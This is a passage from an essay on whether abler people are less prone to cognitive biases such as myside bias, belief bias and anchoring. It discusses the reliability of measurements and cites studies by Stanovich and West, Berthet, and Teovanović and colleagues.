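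The objection about expectations applies here too. A student whose family has driven an Explorer for years without trouble may doubt the statistic without wanting to defend American cars. The participants were also university students, who differ less in ability than the general public, which makes any link between ability and bias harder to see. But several of the correlations were almost exactly zero, which a narrow range of ability wouldn't produce by itself.

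### Knowing what to guard against

Abler people do show less belief bias, which is closely related to myside bias. They are less likely to reject a valid argument, such as the one that whales can walk, just because its conclusion is false.

Stanovich and West think the instructions explain the difference. Researchers testing belief bias tell people to treat the premises as true, however odd they seem, but nobody told the students who read about the car to set aside their feelings about America. When people know they have to ignore their beliefs, abler people do it better, but they may be no quicker to realize they should. Thompson et al. (2018) cite an experiment that fits this explanation, in which instructions to reason logically improved accuracy only among people with high cognitive capacity.

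This might also help to explain why abler people claim to be less biased. A blind-spot questionnaire describes the bias it asks about, and the description works as a warning. An abler student may imagine facing the problem with that warning in mind, and in that case she probably would do better than most. But she gets no such warning when she makes everyday judgements. As far as I know, nobody has tested this explanation.

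### How well can anyone measure a person's bias?

A correlation near zero between ability and a bias can mean that they are unrelated, or that the researcher measured the bias badly. Luck on a test hides relationships in a predictable way. If reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't luck, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the bias task × reliability of the ability test)

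Suppose the true correlation is 0.40 and the ability test has a reliability of 0.90. If the bias task has a reliability of 0.75, a researcher would observe a correlation of about 0.33. If the bias task's reliability is only 0.20, as is plausible for a single question, she would observe about 0.17 and could miss it in a small sample.

Berthet (2021) reviewed how well these tasks measure bias in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*. Many studies had used one question for each bias and added up the results. One total made from 15 such tasks had an internal consistency of 0.48, and two parallel totals made from 13 tasks had 0.37 and 0.23. Results from an intelligence test with such low internal consistency would be hard to publish.

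Asking several questions for each bias works much better. To measure anchoring, Teovanović and colleagues had people make 24 guesses with no anchor, then gave them an anchor for each question and let them guess again. Suppose Nora guesses that 2,000 babies are born in France each day. The computer multiplies this by 1.8 and asks whether the true number is higher or lower than 3,600, after which she guesses 2,400. She has moved 400 of the 1,600 towards the anchor, or 25 per cent. Her average over many questions gives some measure of her own tendency to anchor, which the redwood question can't. Teovanović and colleagues measured seven biases with several items each, and six of the seven measures had a reliability above 0.70.

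Better measurement didn't reveal a strong link with intelligence. Stankov, who worked on that study, reports in *Overemphasized “g”* (2017) that the seven biases fell into two loose groups, whose correlations with intelligence averaged 0.17. If 0.17 is the true correlation between intelligence and being less biased, someone from the top quarter in intelligence would be less biased than someone from the bottom quarter about 62 per cent of the time.

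The biases were also only weakly correlated with each other, at 0.06 on average. By a rough calculation, a 15-task total with an internal consistency of 0.48 would have the same average correlation between its tasks. So those totals may have been unreliable partly because they combined largely unrelated biases. Kakinohana and Pilati (2023), in *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, similarly found that among 409 Brazilians, susceptibility to one bias was a poor predictor of susceptibility to another.

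In the 2012 study, students who said they were much less prone than others to one bias tended to say the same about the other biases. If people who resist anchoring are hardly more likely than others to resist hindsight bias, most people who claim to be less biased in every way must be wrong about some of the biases, whatever their ability.

### Where the advantage is real

| Bias or error | Do abler people show less of it? |
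|---|---|
| Belief bias, with instructions to judge only the logic | Yes |
| Misreading tables and ignoring denominators | Yes, if they are numerate |
| Framing effects | Probably, though West and colleagues chose this bias as one unrelated to ability |
| Outcome bias | Yes, but the difference is often small |
| Anchoring | Disputed |
| Believing repeated statements | Apparently not |
| Myside bias, without a warning | No |

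The second and third rows draw partly on earlier studies that Kakinohana and Pilati describe, in which less numerate people were more affected by framing and more likely to judge a probability by its numerator alone. It is unclear whether anchoring is linked to ability, because Stanovich and West found no link, while Mandel and colleagues found one in the tasks they ran alongside their blind-spot ratings.

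Abler people have the best grounds for claiming an advantage when a problem has a right answer, takes some skill to solve, and contains a sign that a first impression won't be enough. The claim is weakest in political arguments, where they might most like to make it. Numerate partisans can fairly say that they misread fewer tables than other people do, but the evidence from Stagnaro and colleagues doesn't support the claim that politics affects their reading any less.
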